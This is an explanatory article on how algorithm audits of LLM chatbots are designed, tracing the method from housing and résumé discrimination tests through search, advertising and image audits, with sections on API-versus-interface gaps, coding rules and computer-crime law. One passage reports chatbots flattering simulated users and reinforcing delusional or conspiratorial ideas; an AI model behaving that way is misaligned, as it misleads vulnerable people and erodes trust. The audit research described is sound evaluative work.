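# Algorithm audits of LLM chatbots: how they are designed and how they detect discrimination and misrepresentation

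## What an algorithm audit is and what a chatbot audit measures

An algorithm audit is an empirical study that tests a working algorithmic system for harmful behavior. The auditor usually cannot see the system's code, so they send it chosen inputs, record the outputs and compare them with some standard. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) presents the method as a way to study online systems that change constantly, often without notice, and leave no record of what each user saw.

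Researchers audited search engines, advertising systems and face analysis software before they began auditing chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023. These chatbots are built on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large bodies of text to continue a passage with likely words. Chatbot auditors look mainly for two kinds of harm, discrimination and misrepresentation. Discrimination means worse treatment, worse service or demeaning portrayal because of race, gender, dialect or another group trait. Misrepresentation means output that gives a false or distorted picture of an event, a source or a group of people.

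### Definitions and neighboring methods

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits and defined an algorithm audit as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior". A system counts as public if a business uses it commercially or if it operates in a setting such as policing or education. Its behavior is problematic if it causes or could cause harm. Bandy also quotes an earlier definition from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which describes an audit as "collection and analysis of outcomes from a fixed algorithm or defined model". Under that definition, the auditor obtains the outcomes by simulating a population of users.

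The definitions differ in what the auditor examines. Raji and Buolamwini's definition covers a single, fixed algorithm within a larger system, while Bandy's covers the whole system, including any human judgment in it, and allows any empirical method. The narrower definition suited face analysis, where an auditor could run one released version on one set of photographs. It suits chatbots less well because providers change them without notice and the model is only one of several parts that shape an answer.

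A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions and gives a percentage score. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) lists benchmarks among an auditor's tools but cautions that a strong TruthfulQA score does not imply truthfulness in a specialized field. An auditor who borrows benchmark items still has to connect them to a product people use and a harm it might cause.

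Red teaming is closer to an attack. Testers search for any prompt that makes the system fail, and one success proves that the failure is possible. Most auditors want to know how often the failure occurs among the prompts that ordinary people send, which one success does not show.

Companies also audit themselves. In the framework of Raji and Smart (2020), a dedicated team of employees examines a product during development, and its findings can lead the company to abandon the product. Such a team sees documents and data that outsiders do not. However, Mökander and colleagues warn that an internal auditor may collude with the company, and that managers may ignore findings that threaten the business.

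Algorithm audits are only loosely comparable to financial audits, in which an accountant checks a company's books, with its cooperation, against established rules. Bandy, following an earlier paper by Sandvig and colleagues, traces algorithm audits to government economists who tested for racial discrimination in housing. Regulators and lawmakers use the word "audit" more broadly. DRCF's *Algorithmic audit*, a paper from a forum of four British digital regulators, covers everything from checking governance documents to testing outputs and inspecting a system's inner workings. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes.

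### What auditors examine, and for what purpose

*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) describes auditing as a way to evaluate both the functionality and the impact of a system. Functionality concerns whether the system does its job, such as whether a chatbot with web search gives the right date for an event. Societal impact concerns whom the system harms. A chatbot can answer accurately on average and still serve speakers of one language badly, so a good result on functionality does not rule out harm.

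Most audits measure outputs and infer their impact. Bandy's review excluded nine papers because they studied how people experience an algorithm rather than what it does. The inference from outputs to harm is weak when nobody knows how many people send prompts like the audit's or whether they believe the answers.

An audit's design depends on its aim. To diagnose a problem, auditors need only enough evidence that it exists. For public accountability, they must also name the system and its owner. *LLMs as information warriors?* (Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition from Birhane and colleagues, who treat accountability as part of what makes an assessment an audit. There is some evidence that naming works. Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies in an earlier face analysis audit released new versions within seven months, with smaller gaps between groups.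 Explaining what causes a problem is harder, because auditors must change one feature at a time and hold the others constant. To monitor a system over time, auditors repeat the same test, but Mökander and colleagues note that most existing procedures are snapshots rather than continuous audits.

Their own proposal has three layers. A governance audit examines the procedures, incentives and risk management of the company that develops a language model. A model audit examines the model's training data and properties such as robustness and truthfulness, after initial training but before anyone adapts the model for a product. An application audit examines a product that uses the model, including its purpose, its legality and its effects over time. Governance auditors need access to documents and staff, model auditors need access to the model's parameters, and application auditors often need only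 inputs and outputs.

Chatbot audits belong to the application layer, where Mökander and colleagues think discrimination is best assessed, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the context and the jurisdiction. They assume that the provider cooperates, but most chatbot auditors work from outside, without the provider's help or privileged access. These auditors aim to expose harms more than to give assurance.

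### Between the prompt and the answer

Neumann and Singh argue in *Caught in the Cascade* that auditors concentrate on the model and the finished application, and so miss the layers between them. When a user asks a chatbot about a news event, for example, the product adds a system prompt, which contains hidden instructions from the provider on matters such as tone and safety. It may also add memory, which consists of details saved from earlier conversations. A router may choose between a fast model and a slower one. If web search is on, software sends a query to a search engine and passes the resulting pages to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer, which filters may block or change before the user sees it.

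These parts can affect one another. Neumann and Singh imagine a mental health chatbot whose user writes that they feel overwhelmed. The chatbot's memory supplies recent messages about deadlines and late nights, the mention of work triggers a workplace counseling protocol, and a safety filter escalates the case as possible burnout. Testing the model alone would show that it recognizes distress. The escalation would appear only in a test of the whole product, which would not show which part produced it.

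Chance enters as well. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how far the draw favors the highest score. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Take two candidates with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the higher-scoring token has a probability of about 73 percent. At T = 0.5 the figure rises to 88 percent, and at T = 2 it falls to 62 percent. As T approaches zero, the software picks the top token almost every time. One different token early on can send the rest of an answer in another direction, so two people who type the same question may read different answers. Auditors call this run-to-run variation,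 and it has other hidden sources too, such as changes in how the provider routes requests.

### Why a test through the API may not describe the chatbot

An application programming interface (API) lets a program send prompts directly to a model. It is cheap and fast, and the researcher can often set the temperature and write the system prompt. Many studies of "ChatGPT" have therefore tested a model through the API, without the surrounding product.

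In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, five times through the API and five times through the web interface. They switched off memory and, where they could, web search, and submitted the prompts in each pair within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, but some individual gaps were much larger. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94 percent through the API and 75 percent through the interface.

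For an audit of discrimination, their results on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, are more troubling than the average. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 percent) but lower through the interface (90.8 to 93.9 percent), so a researcher with only API results would have recommended the wrong product.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chatbot. They added system prompts that had circulated publicly, and the average gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy. They could not confirm that the API and the chatbot interface used the same version of each model, so part of the gap may come from different models and not from the layers around them. This uncertainty matters much more for explaining a chatbot's behavior than for describing it, since users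 get the interface's answer whatever the cause.

How closely API answers match ChatGPT's depends on what the auditor measures. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and to the API, three times each. For runs with web search on, they compared the cited pages by Jaccard overlap, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both lists. Two answers that each cite six pages and share one have an overlap of 1/11, or 9 percent. The cited pages overlapped by 17 to 18 percent between repeated runs within ChatGPT or within the API, and by 10.9 percent between the two. The medical concepts in the answers were more stable, overlapping by 62 percent within either one and 59 percent between them. An API study might therefore reflect the medical content of ChatGPT's answers fairly well but their sources poorly.

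An auditor also cannot apply a standard correction for the gap between API and chat interface results, because the gap changes direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user voiced delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior, such as flattery or reinforcement of delusions, through the API as in the ChatGPT interface. GPT-5 behaved worse in the interface, by a smaller margin. The sample is small, with 14 conversations per combination of model and access route, but *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) also reports a gap that changed. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored a pseudo-scientific claim at about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still 75, but the web score had fallen to nearly zero.

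Audit results can change over time even when auditors access the model by the same route. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with August results from the same API endpoint, whose name had not changed. Negative behavior outweighed positive behavior about tenfold in August, but in October positive behavior outweighed negative by a similar order of magnitude.

### Facts, sources and groups

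Misrepresentation covers three faults, and an auditor needs a different standard for each. One is getting the facts of an event wrong. Makhortykh and colleagues asked chatbots whether Ukraine had made up the massacre of civilians in Bucha in 2022. They judged each answer against a baseline of "no", supported by a news investigation.

A chatbot misrepresents a source when it cites an article for a statement that the article does not contain. If the statement is true, a fact-checker with a list of correct answers would accept it, and only someone who opened the article would notice the error.

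Search results can misrepresent a group without containing a false statement. Bandy describes an audit by Kay and colleagues in which women appeared less often in Google's image results for occupations than US labor statistics would predict. Each photograph was genuine, and only the set as a whole was distorted, so the auditors had to compare many results with an official statistic. This kind of misrepresentation overlaps with discrimination because it can demean the people it portrays.

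### The choices in every audit

Every auditor has to make the same seven choices, whether or not the published report states them. Makhortykh and colleagues' study of disinformation about Russia's war in Ukraine is a useful example because it documents nearly all of them.

| Choice | What the auditor decides | Makhortykh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | Product, version and route of access | Google Bard (later Gemini), Bing Copilot and Perplexity, by hand |
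| Prompts | Topics and wording | 28 questions on common Kremlin disinformation narratives |
| Conditions | What varies and what stays fixed | English, Ukrainian and Russian; a new chat for each prompt; one university network |
| Repetitions | Number of runs | One answer per prompt, language and chatbot in each round |
| Baseline | Standard for a good answer | A short answer agreed by the researchers, with a supporting source |
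| Codebook | Written rules for sorting answers | Accuracy; mention of the Russian version; rebuttal of that version |
| Comparison | Which results to set side by side | Chatbots, languages, and October 2023 against May 2024 |

Whether an audit detects a harm can depend on the prompt format. Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* describes a compressed model that looked harmless on standard tests but introduced stereotypes in about a quarter of its answers to open questions, such as one about late-paying tenants of different ages. An LLM judge (a language model that labels another model's output) scored the answers.

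Many audit designs limit repetition to save work. Makhortykh and colleagues collected 504 answers, one for each combination of 28 prompts, three languages, three chatbots and two rounds. When the answer to a particular prompt changed between rounds, they therefore could not tell whether the chatbot had changed or its answers varied from run to run. Auditors can address this by running several instances, meaning separate runs of the whole set of prompts, but this multiplies the labor when people enter the prompts by hand.

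Baselines and codebooks directly affect the error rate. The baseline answer to the question of when the war in Ukraine began was 2014. Coders marked an answer false if it gave 2022 without mentioning 2014, and partly true if it presented the two dates as separate events. Another team could defensibly have accepted 2022 as the start of the full-scale invasion, and would have reported fewer errors from the same answers. The treatment of refusals also affects the error rate. Makhortykh and colleagues put them in a separate category, but an auditor who counts refusals as failures will report a higher error rate than one who leaves them out.

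### Agreement between coders

Even with a good codebook, two people may sort the same answer differently. Auditors therefore have two coders label a sample independently and report Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label the same 100 answers as accurate or inaccurate. They both choose "accurate" for 70 answers and "inaccurate" for 10, and they disagree on the other 20, with 10 disagreements in each direction. Their observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder chose "accurate" 80 times, so if they had labeled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the answers. Chance would therefore account for most of their agreement. Kappa adjusts for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would give.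 Here, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Makhortykh and colleagues reached intercoder agreement (kappa) of 0.78 for accuracy, 1 for whether an answer mentioned the Russian version of events, and 0.96 for whether it rebutted that version. Agreement was probably lower for accuracy because grading it takes more judgment than spotting a mention. Coders can respond to a low kappa by revising their rules. Bandy and a second coder got 0.42 when they first sorted a sample of audits by type of harm, then revised the scheme and got 1.0 on a new sample. But kappa measures only consistency, so two coders who apply the same mistaken baseline can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

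## From housing discrimination tests to algorithm audits, 1970s to 2014

Activists began the field tests that algorithm auditors later adapted. In the 1940s and 1950s, before US statutes protected civil rights, civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination and used the evidence to press for change, according to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021). Congress banned racial discrimination in housing in 1968, and audits became a tool for enforcing the ban. Local volunteer groups had run these audits for seven years when the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) spent $1 million on a national audit in 1977, according to Saltman's *Housing Discrimination* (1979).

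### Matched pairs in the housing market

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) describes how about 300 Black and 300 white auditors posed as home seekers in 40 metropolitan areas for the HUD study. Supervisors paired a Black and a white auditor of the same sex and matched them as closely as possible on age, general appearance, income and family size. Both visited the same agent separately and asked for the same housing. Each then filled in a standard form, and partners could not compare notes until all the audits in their area were over. The pairs completed 3,264 audits.

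Rental agents treated the white auditor better on housing availability in 48 percent of audits and the Black auditor better in 21 percent. In the other 31 percent there was no difference. Wienk and colleagues subtracted 21 from 48 and reported discrimination of 27 percent. The figure for home sales was 15 percent.

They subtracted because an agent may treat two visitors differently for reasons other than race, such as someone renting the apartment between the two visits. If such accidents favor each partner equally often, subtraction removes their effect. But it also subtracts any real bias against white visitors, so 27 percent is a net figure, not the share of agents who discriminate. Wienk and colleagues nonetheless treated it as that share when they calculated that a Black renter who visits four agents has a 72 percent chance of meeting discrimination at least once (1 − 0.73⁴ = 0.72).

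The study measured the national market, and its estimates for individual areas were imprecise because most areas had only 30 to 50 audits of each type. In one area the estimate was 30 percent, but the true level could have been as low as 3 percent or as high as 57 percent. HUD warned readers not to rank the areas.

The two auditors in an in-person test always differ in more than race, however well they are matched. They also know what the study is about and may unintentionally behave differently in front of an agent or employer. Because auditors are expensive, a study may rely on a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can distort the result.

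### The résumé experiment

A correspondence test avoids these problems by using written applications instead of people. The researcher sends matched applications that differ only in a cue such as a name. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002.

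They started from real résumés that job seekers had posted online, removed the names and contact details, and replaced the schools and employers with ones in the other city. To find names that signal race, they searched Massachusetts birth records for first names much more common among Black or white babies. They then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many respondents did not identify as Black. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one résumé and a white-sounding name to the other.

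The random draw allows a causal conclusion. For résumé i, let Yᵢ(W) be 1 if the employer would call back an applicant with a white-sounding name, and 0 if not. Let Yᵢ(B) be the same for a Black-sounding name. The effect of the name on that résumé is

Yᵢ(W) − Yᵢ(B)

Nobody can observe this difference directly, because the employer sees the résumé under only one name. But assigning the names at random makes the two sets of résumés alike on average in everything else, including features the researchers did not measure. The gap between the two callback rates therefore estimates the average effect of the name.

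Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers 4,870 résumés, half with white-sounding names and half with Black-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the first group and 6.45 percent of the second. This 3.2-percentage-point difference is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks, about the same benefit as eight extra years of experience. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-sounding names.

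A single applicant or employer would have seen little of this. Eighty-three percent of the advertisements produced no callbacks. Employers favored applicants with white-sounding names in 8.4 percent of cases and those with Black-sounding names in 3.5 percent, and any one of those employers might have had another reason for the choice.

The experiment measures the effect of a name, which may suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by comparing callbacks with the education of mothers who chose each name, and found little relationship. The experiment also stops at the callback, so it misses any discrimination in later job offers. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 hiring audits that found substantial further discrimination after the callback, though only 13 of the audits followed applicants as far as a job offer. Researchers have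 since run correspondence tests on language models, which may have the same two limitations.

### From many landlords to one platform

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the audit to online platforms in *Auditing Algorithms: Research Methods for Detecting Discrimination on Internet Platforms*. Their first example is SABRE, a flight booking system that American Airlines and IBM launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were using it to book flights on many airlines. American Airlines employees noticed that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best one, and began choosing ranking criteria that favored the company's flights, a practice they called "screen science".

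Travel agents and competitors eventually noticed that the first result was often an American Airlines flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for creating the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

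SABRE's bias was crude enough for its users to spot. Sandvig and colleagues worried more about harm that appears only as a statistical pattern. In 2012, some women on YouTube marked their videos as "responses" to popular topical clips and used thumbnails that showed their cleavage, which presumably made YouTube more likely to recommend those videos next. If this happened often enough, viewers interested in politics would regularly be shown sexual images. A single such recommendation could have many causes, and the viewer might be happy with it. The harm would come from how often it happened across many viewers, which no individual could see, especially on a platform that personalizes its results. Nobody had measured that frequency, so the example shows why an audit might be necessary but not that YouTube had done harm.

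Moving audits online also shifted their target from a whole market to individual companies. Housing auditors visited many agents to estimate how common discrimination was, and no single agent mattered much. Online, one company may control most of a market. Sandvig and colleagues cite a Google search share of up to 98 percent in some countries, which leaves little reason to survey "all search engine providers." Each platform also needs its own auditing software. Sandvig and colleagues therefore compared an algorithm audit to investigative reporting or a prosecution, and expected powerful companies to resist.

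A housing auditor samples agents and can generalize to the market, while a platform auditor samples inputs, such as searches or user profiles, and can generalize only to how that platform treats similar inputs. Many tests of one chatbot can therefore give a precise error rate for that chatbot without providing any information about its competitors.

### The five designs

Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to audit a platform. The designs differ mainly in who supplies the input, which largely determines whether an auditor can identify a cause.

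| Design | Source of the input | What the auditor can infer about cause | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | None; the auditor reads the code | How the rules work on paper, but often not their effect on real data | Trade secrecy |
| Noninvasive user audit | Ordinary users going about their business | Very little, since users differ in many ways at once | Finding a representative sample and getting accurate reports |
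| Scraping audit | A script that sends repeated requests | Little, without random assignment | Terms of service and computer-crime law |
| Sock puppet audit | Software that poses as users | The effect of a trait that the auditor assigns at random | The same legal risk, plus the use of false data |
| Crowdsourced audit | Paid or volunteer testers following instructions | The effect of an assigned trait, if the testers are otherwise comparable | Cost and recruitment |

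**Code audit.** Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure, the remedy suggested by the SABRE case, would work for modern platforms. Companies guard their code, and publishing it can help spammers. Reddit, a discussion site that published most of its code, kept one part secret to avoid helping them. An expert third party could examine the code in confidence, but would still have to understand it. Large teams write these systems, and no line of code instructs the computer to discriminate if a user is not white.

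More fundamentally, the harm may come from the combination of code and data. A formula that scores tenants by neighborhood could put Black applicants at the bottom of the list in a segregated city, even if it never mentions race. When a formula has many variables, the only practical way to learn what it will do is to run it on specific values. Expert programmers disagreed publicly about what part of Reddit's published ranking code did. Reddit users investigating the code put data into it and watched the results, which is close to what an auditor does from outside.

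In a **noninvasive user audit**, users answer questions about their experience or share their searches and results. The platform has little reason to object because the researchers don't interact with it. But if poorer users report worse search results, they may also live in different places, use different devices and search for different things, and the auditor cannot tell which of these matters. People also misremember what they saw, and they may be unwilling to share searches about their health or money. Software that automatically records pages solves only the memory problem. Vecchione and colleagues describe how the news organization The Markup later took this approach with a panel of people who installed a custom browser that tracked their Facebook and YouTube accounts.

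In one **scraping audit**, a journalist at *The Atlantic* requested Netflix pages one after another and found that the company sorted films into 76,897 "micro-genres". Scraping works well for finding out what a platform contains or publishes. It is less useful for detecting discrimination, because the script does not act like a user and the researcher does not randomly assign anything.

The **sock puppet audit** is the design most similar to the résumé experiment. The auditor creates artificial users with different traits and compares how the platform treats them. These can include traits that real people may not want to discuss with a researcher, such as HIV status or poverty. But the design also puts false data into the system, and Sandvig and colleagues did not know how much an auditor could add before the audit changed the platform's behavior. They thought large platforms would probably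 be unaffected, but expected legal problems to rule the design out in many important cases.

**Crowdsourced audit.** Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design. It replaces the software with people, whom researchers could recruit through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A handful of hired testers, as in the housing audits, would produce too little data, but a crowd might produce enough. Real people using a website would also be unlikely to break the rules against automated access. Sandvig and colleagues admitted that it seemed absurd for the law to forbid software from imitating users but allow people to be hired for the same tasks.

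Some crowdsourced audits need no deception. For example, testers in different countries could run the same search and save the results. Such a study can show that results differ between countries but not exactly why, because testers are not randomly assigned to countries and those who use their own accounts have different histories. Having testers adopt assigned personas gives the researcher more control but reintroduces false data.

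Volunteers can also do the work. Users of the site BiddingForTravel pooled their bids on Priceline, where customers named their own price for hotel rooms, and came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed was false. Sandvig and colleagues hoped that more systematic groups like this could hold platforms to account. In 2026, researchers recruited a crowd to audit chatbots.

### Deception without consent

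Both kinds of traditional audit break ordinary rules of research ethics. The people being studied do not know it and have not agreed to it. Honest landlords and employers lose time to fake applicants, and the researcher is often trying to show that some of the people being studied are breaking the law. Many published audits do not mention telling participants afterward. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) points out that telling them can itself cause harm, from discomfort to legal consequences.

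Sandvig and colleagues defended the deception in audits by citing the Belmont Report, the US statement of principles for research on human subjects, under which researchers should weigh risks against benefits. They argued that asking for consent would defeat the test, and that evidence of discrimination is valuable enough to justify wasting a little of people's time. They did not think this excused every deception. In 2001 a business professor at Columbia University studied customer service by writing to New York restaurants and falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued. Sandvig and colleagues thought his research question was too minor to justify the distress he caused.

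By this reasoning, platform audits should be easier to defend than housing audits, since a large company would barely notice the extra computing. The argument is convincing when an audit involves only the company's servers, but less so when fake profiles or job advertisements reach other users, who have not agreed to the audit either. Auditors can design their tests to reduce this risk. For example, the computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove proposed testing hiring websites with invented job seekers and jobs, and planned to state on every fake profile and posting that it was not real.

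### Computer-crime law

In 2014 the law was the greater threat to auditors. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a US crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Many websites' terms of service prohibit fake accounts and automated downloading, so a prosecutor could argue that an auditor who ignored the terms had no authorization. A lawyer had told one member of Sandvig's four-person team that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Some scholarly associations also expected researchers to obey terms of service, which could make an audit impossible to publish. Sandvig and colleagues called for a CFAA exception for audits in the public interest, and for ethical guidelines that would sometimes let researchers break a platform's rules.

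Sandvig, Karahalios, Wilson and Mislove, with a journalism group, challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court in 2016. Only Wilson and Mislove's free speech claim remained by the time the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). The court ruled that violating a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. The judge reasoned that terms are long, change often and go mostly unread, and that enforcing them through criminal law would let website owners decide what counts as a crime. Under the ruling, a person accesses a site without authorization only by getting around an "authentication gate", such as a password check. Wilson and Mislove planned to log in with accounts they had created themselves and to pay any fees, so their research would not be a crime under the act. The judge then dismissed the case without deciding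 whether the Constitution protected the research.

The ruling did not bind courts elsewhere, as the law firm ZwillGen (2020) noted. The Supreme Court addressed the same statute a year later in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had violated department policy by using his valid login to look up a license plate for money. The court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded authorized access, because the database was open to him whatever his motive. It called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry," meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a system. The majority warned that the government's broader reading could criminalize using a pseudonym on Facebook, and cited a brief by Karahalios and others about online civil rights testing.

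In a footnote, the court declined to say whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can count too. The security expert Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found this confusing because Van Buren had broken a policy and won. An essay for the American Constitution Society, *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, argued that a letter telling someone to stay off a website should carry the same legal force as a password. The judge in *Sandvig v. Barr* had also left open what effect such letters have and whether breaking a site's terms could bring civil liability.

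By 2021, an auditor who opened an ordinary account and used only the parts of a site open to any user faced much less risk of prosecution than in 2014, though a company could still sue. This weakened one of the main reasons for preferring crowds to sock puppets. With sock puppets, auditors can control more tightly what each user does, and large numbers of them cost less to run.

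## Audits of search, advertising and face analysis, 2013 to 2021

Researchers audited search, advertising and face analysis systems in the 2010s without waiting for the courts to reduce their legal risk. Chatbot auditors later borrowed four tools from these audits: names that signal race, identical control accounts, official statistics as a baseline, and separate error rates for each group.

### Names and arrest ads

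Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, paid Google to show its ads when someone searched for a person's name. Some ads were neutral, and others suggested that the person had an arrest record. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether the arrest ads appeared more often for names that suggest a Black person. A search for her own name produced an arrest ad, although she found no arrest record for that name in the company's database.

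She started with 63 first names, nearly all from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment and a study of California birth records. An ad appeared only when a search matched the exact first and last name the company had bid on, so she collected the full names of 2,184 real people from web pages and a people-search site. She used their photographs to check whether the first names indicated race. Of the people pictured, 88 percent of those with Black-identifying first names appeared to be Black, and 96 percent of those with white-identifying first names appeared to be white. In the fall of 2012, she searched for each full name once on Google and once on the website of the news agency Reuters, which carried Google's ads.

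| Site | First names | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters | White-identifying | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google | White-identifying | 66 | 53 (80%) |

Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 times on Reuters and less than once in 100 on Google. But the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than those odds imply, because the significance test treats every ad as a separate observation, and ads for people who share a first name may be similar. On Reuters, for example, 81 percent of the company's ads for people called Dustin, a white-identifying name, suggested an arrest.

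The percentages also exclude searches that produced no Instant Checkmate ad. Sweeney searched for 835 Black-identifying names and 1,349 white-identifying ones. Across all these names, Google showed about 40 arrest ads per 100 Black-identifying names and 4 per 100 white-identifying names, a far larger gap than the one between 92 and 80 percent.

Sweeney's audit showed which names drew arrest ads, but only data from inside Google or Instant Checkmate could have shown why. Google let an advertiser supply several ad texts for the same name and, over time, showed the most-clicked text most often. Instant Checkmate might have supplied arrest texts mainly for Black-identifying names. Or it might have supplied the same texts for all names, and people might have clicked the arrest ads more often when the name sounded Black. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it assigned texts by last name.

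### Identical accounts as a measure of noise

Sweeney's list happened to contain 62 full names twice. On Reuters, the two searches produced different ads for 37 of these names, the same ad for 7 and no ad for 18. Such variation tends to average out over thousands of names, but it can make a comparison between a few users unreliable.

In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) studied how far Google and Bing tailor results to each user. Two people may also get different results because the search engine has just updated its index, their requests reach different data centers, or the company is running an experiment on one of them. The paper extended a 2013 study that had developed a way to measure this noise. Earlier searches can also affect results. When the researchers searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a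 clothing chain, the results included its stores in Hawaii. This carry-over disappeared after about ten minutes.

The researchers removed as much noise as they could. They sent each query from all the accounts at the same moment, from neighboring internet addresses to a single address at the search company, and waited 11 minutes before the next query. They used the ordinary search page because search APIs sometimes return different results. To measure the remaining noise, they added a control account, set up identically to one of the test accounts. The gender experiment, for example, had a male account, a female account, an account with gender "other" and a second female account as the control, so any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise.

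The same idea let them study real users. They recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts, and had each person's browser run 80 searches. For every search, two newly created accounts sent the same query at the same time. At each position on the results page, the researchers calculated

personalization = P(user's result ≠ control's result) − P(one control's result ≠ the other's)

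where P is the share of searches in which the two results differed. On average, the difference was 11.7 percentage points for Google and 15.8 for Bing. Unlike the subtraction in the HUD housing study, this one removes only noise, because the control accounts measure it separately.

Noise can also affect some measures more than others. In a pilot test, Hannák and colleagues compared two identical browsers on Google. The sets of pages they received were almost the same, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.998, but the order varied more. They measured order with Kendall's tau:

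τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Two identical rankings have a tau of 1. If one list runs A, B, C and the other A, C, B, two of the three pairs are in the same order in both lists and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Results from the identical browsers had an average tau of 0.88, so an auditor who treated every change in order as personalization would have found personalization between two identical users.

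In the experiments with artificial accounts, only logging in and the location of the IP address changed the results by more than the noise. Gender, age, browser and search history had no measurable effect. That does not rule out an effect of years of real use, because the researchers scripted the accounts' behavior. The experiments date from 2012 and 2013, and Hannák and colleagues warned that such findings may hold only briefly, but chatbot auditors still use their method of identical controls when they run several instances of the same prompts.

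### Women in image results

A control account can show that two users get different results, but not whether the results they share represent the world fairly. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the share of women in Google's image results for occupations with an outside standard, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures on women in the US workforce.

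They downloaded the top 100 images for each of 96 occupations and had three paid workers label the gender of the people in each image. They dropped the occupations they could not measure reliably. For example, many firefighters were dark silhouettes that some workers labeled as male, hairdressers appeared alongside their clients, and "dishwasher" mostly returned machines. The gender mix of the 45 remaining occupations was not detectably different from that of all 535 occupations in the official data, so the filtering probably did not skew the sample.

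For an occupation in which half the workers are women, their model predicted that about 45 percent of the images would show women, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39 to 48 percent. They also found some evidence that the images exaggerated existing imbalances, pushing male-dominated jobs toward all-male results and female-dominated jobs toward all-female ones. A curve with this effect fitted the data better than one without it, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The general underrepresentation of women and the exaggeration added up in male-dominated jobs, so women were scarcer in the images than at work, but the two effects roughly canceled out in female-dominated jobs.

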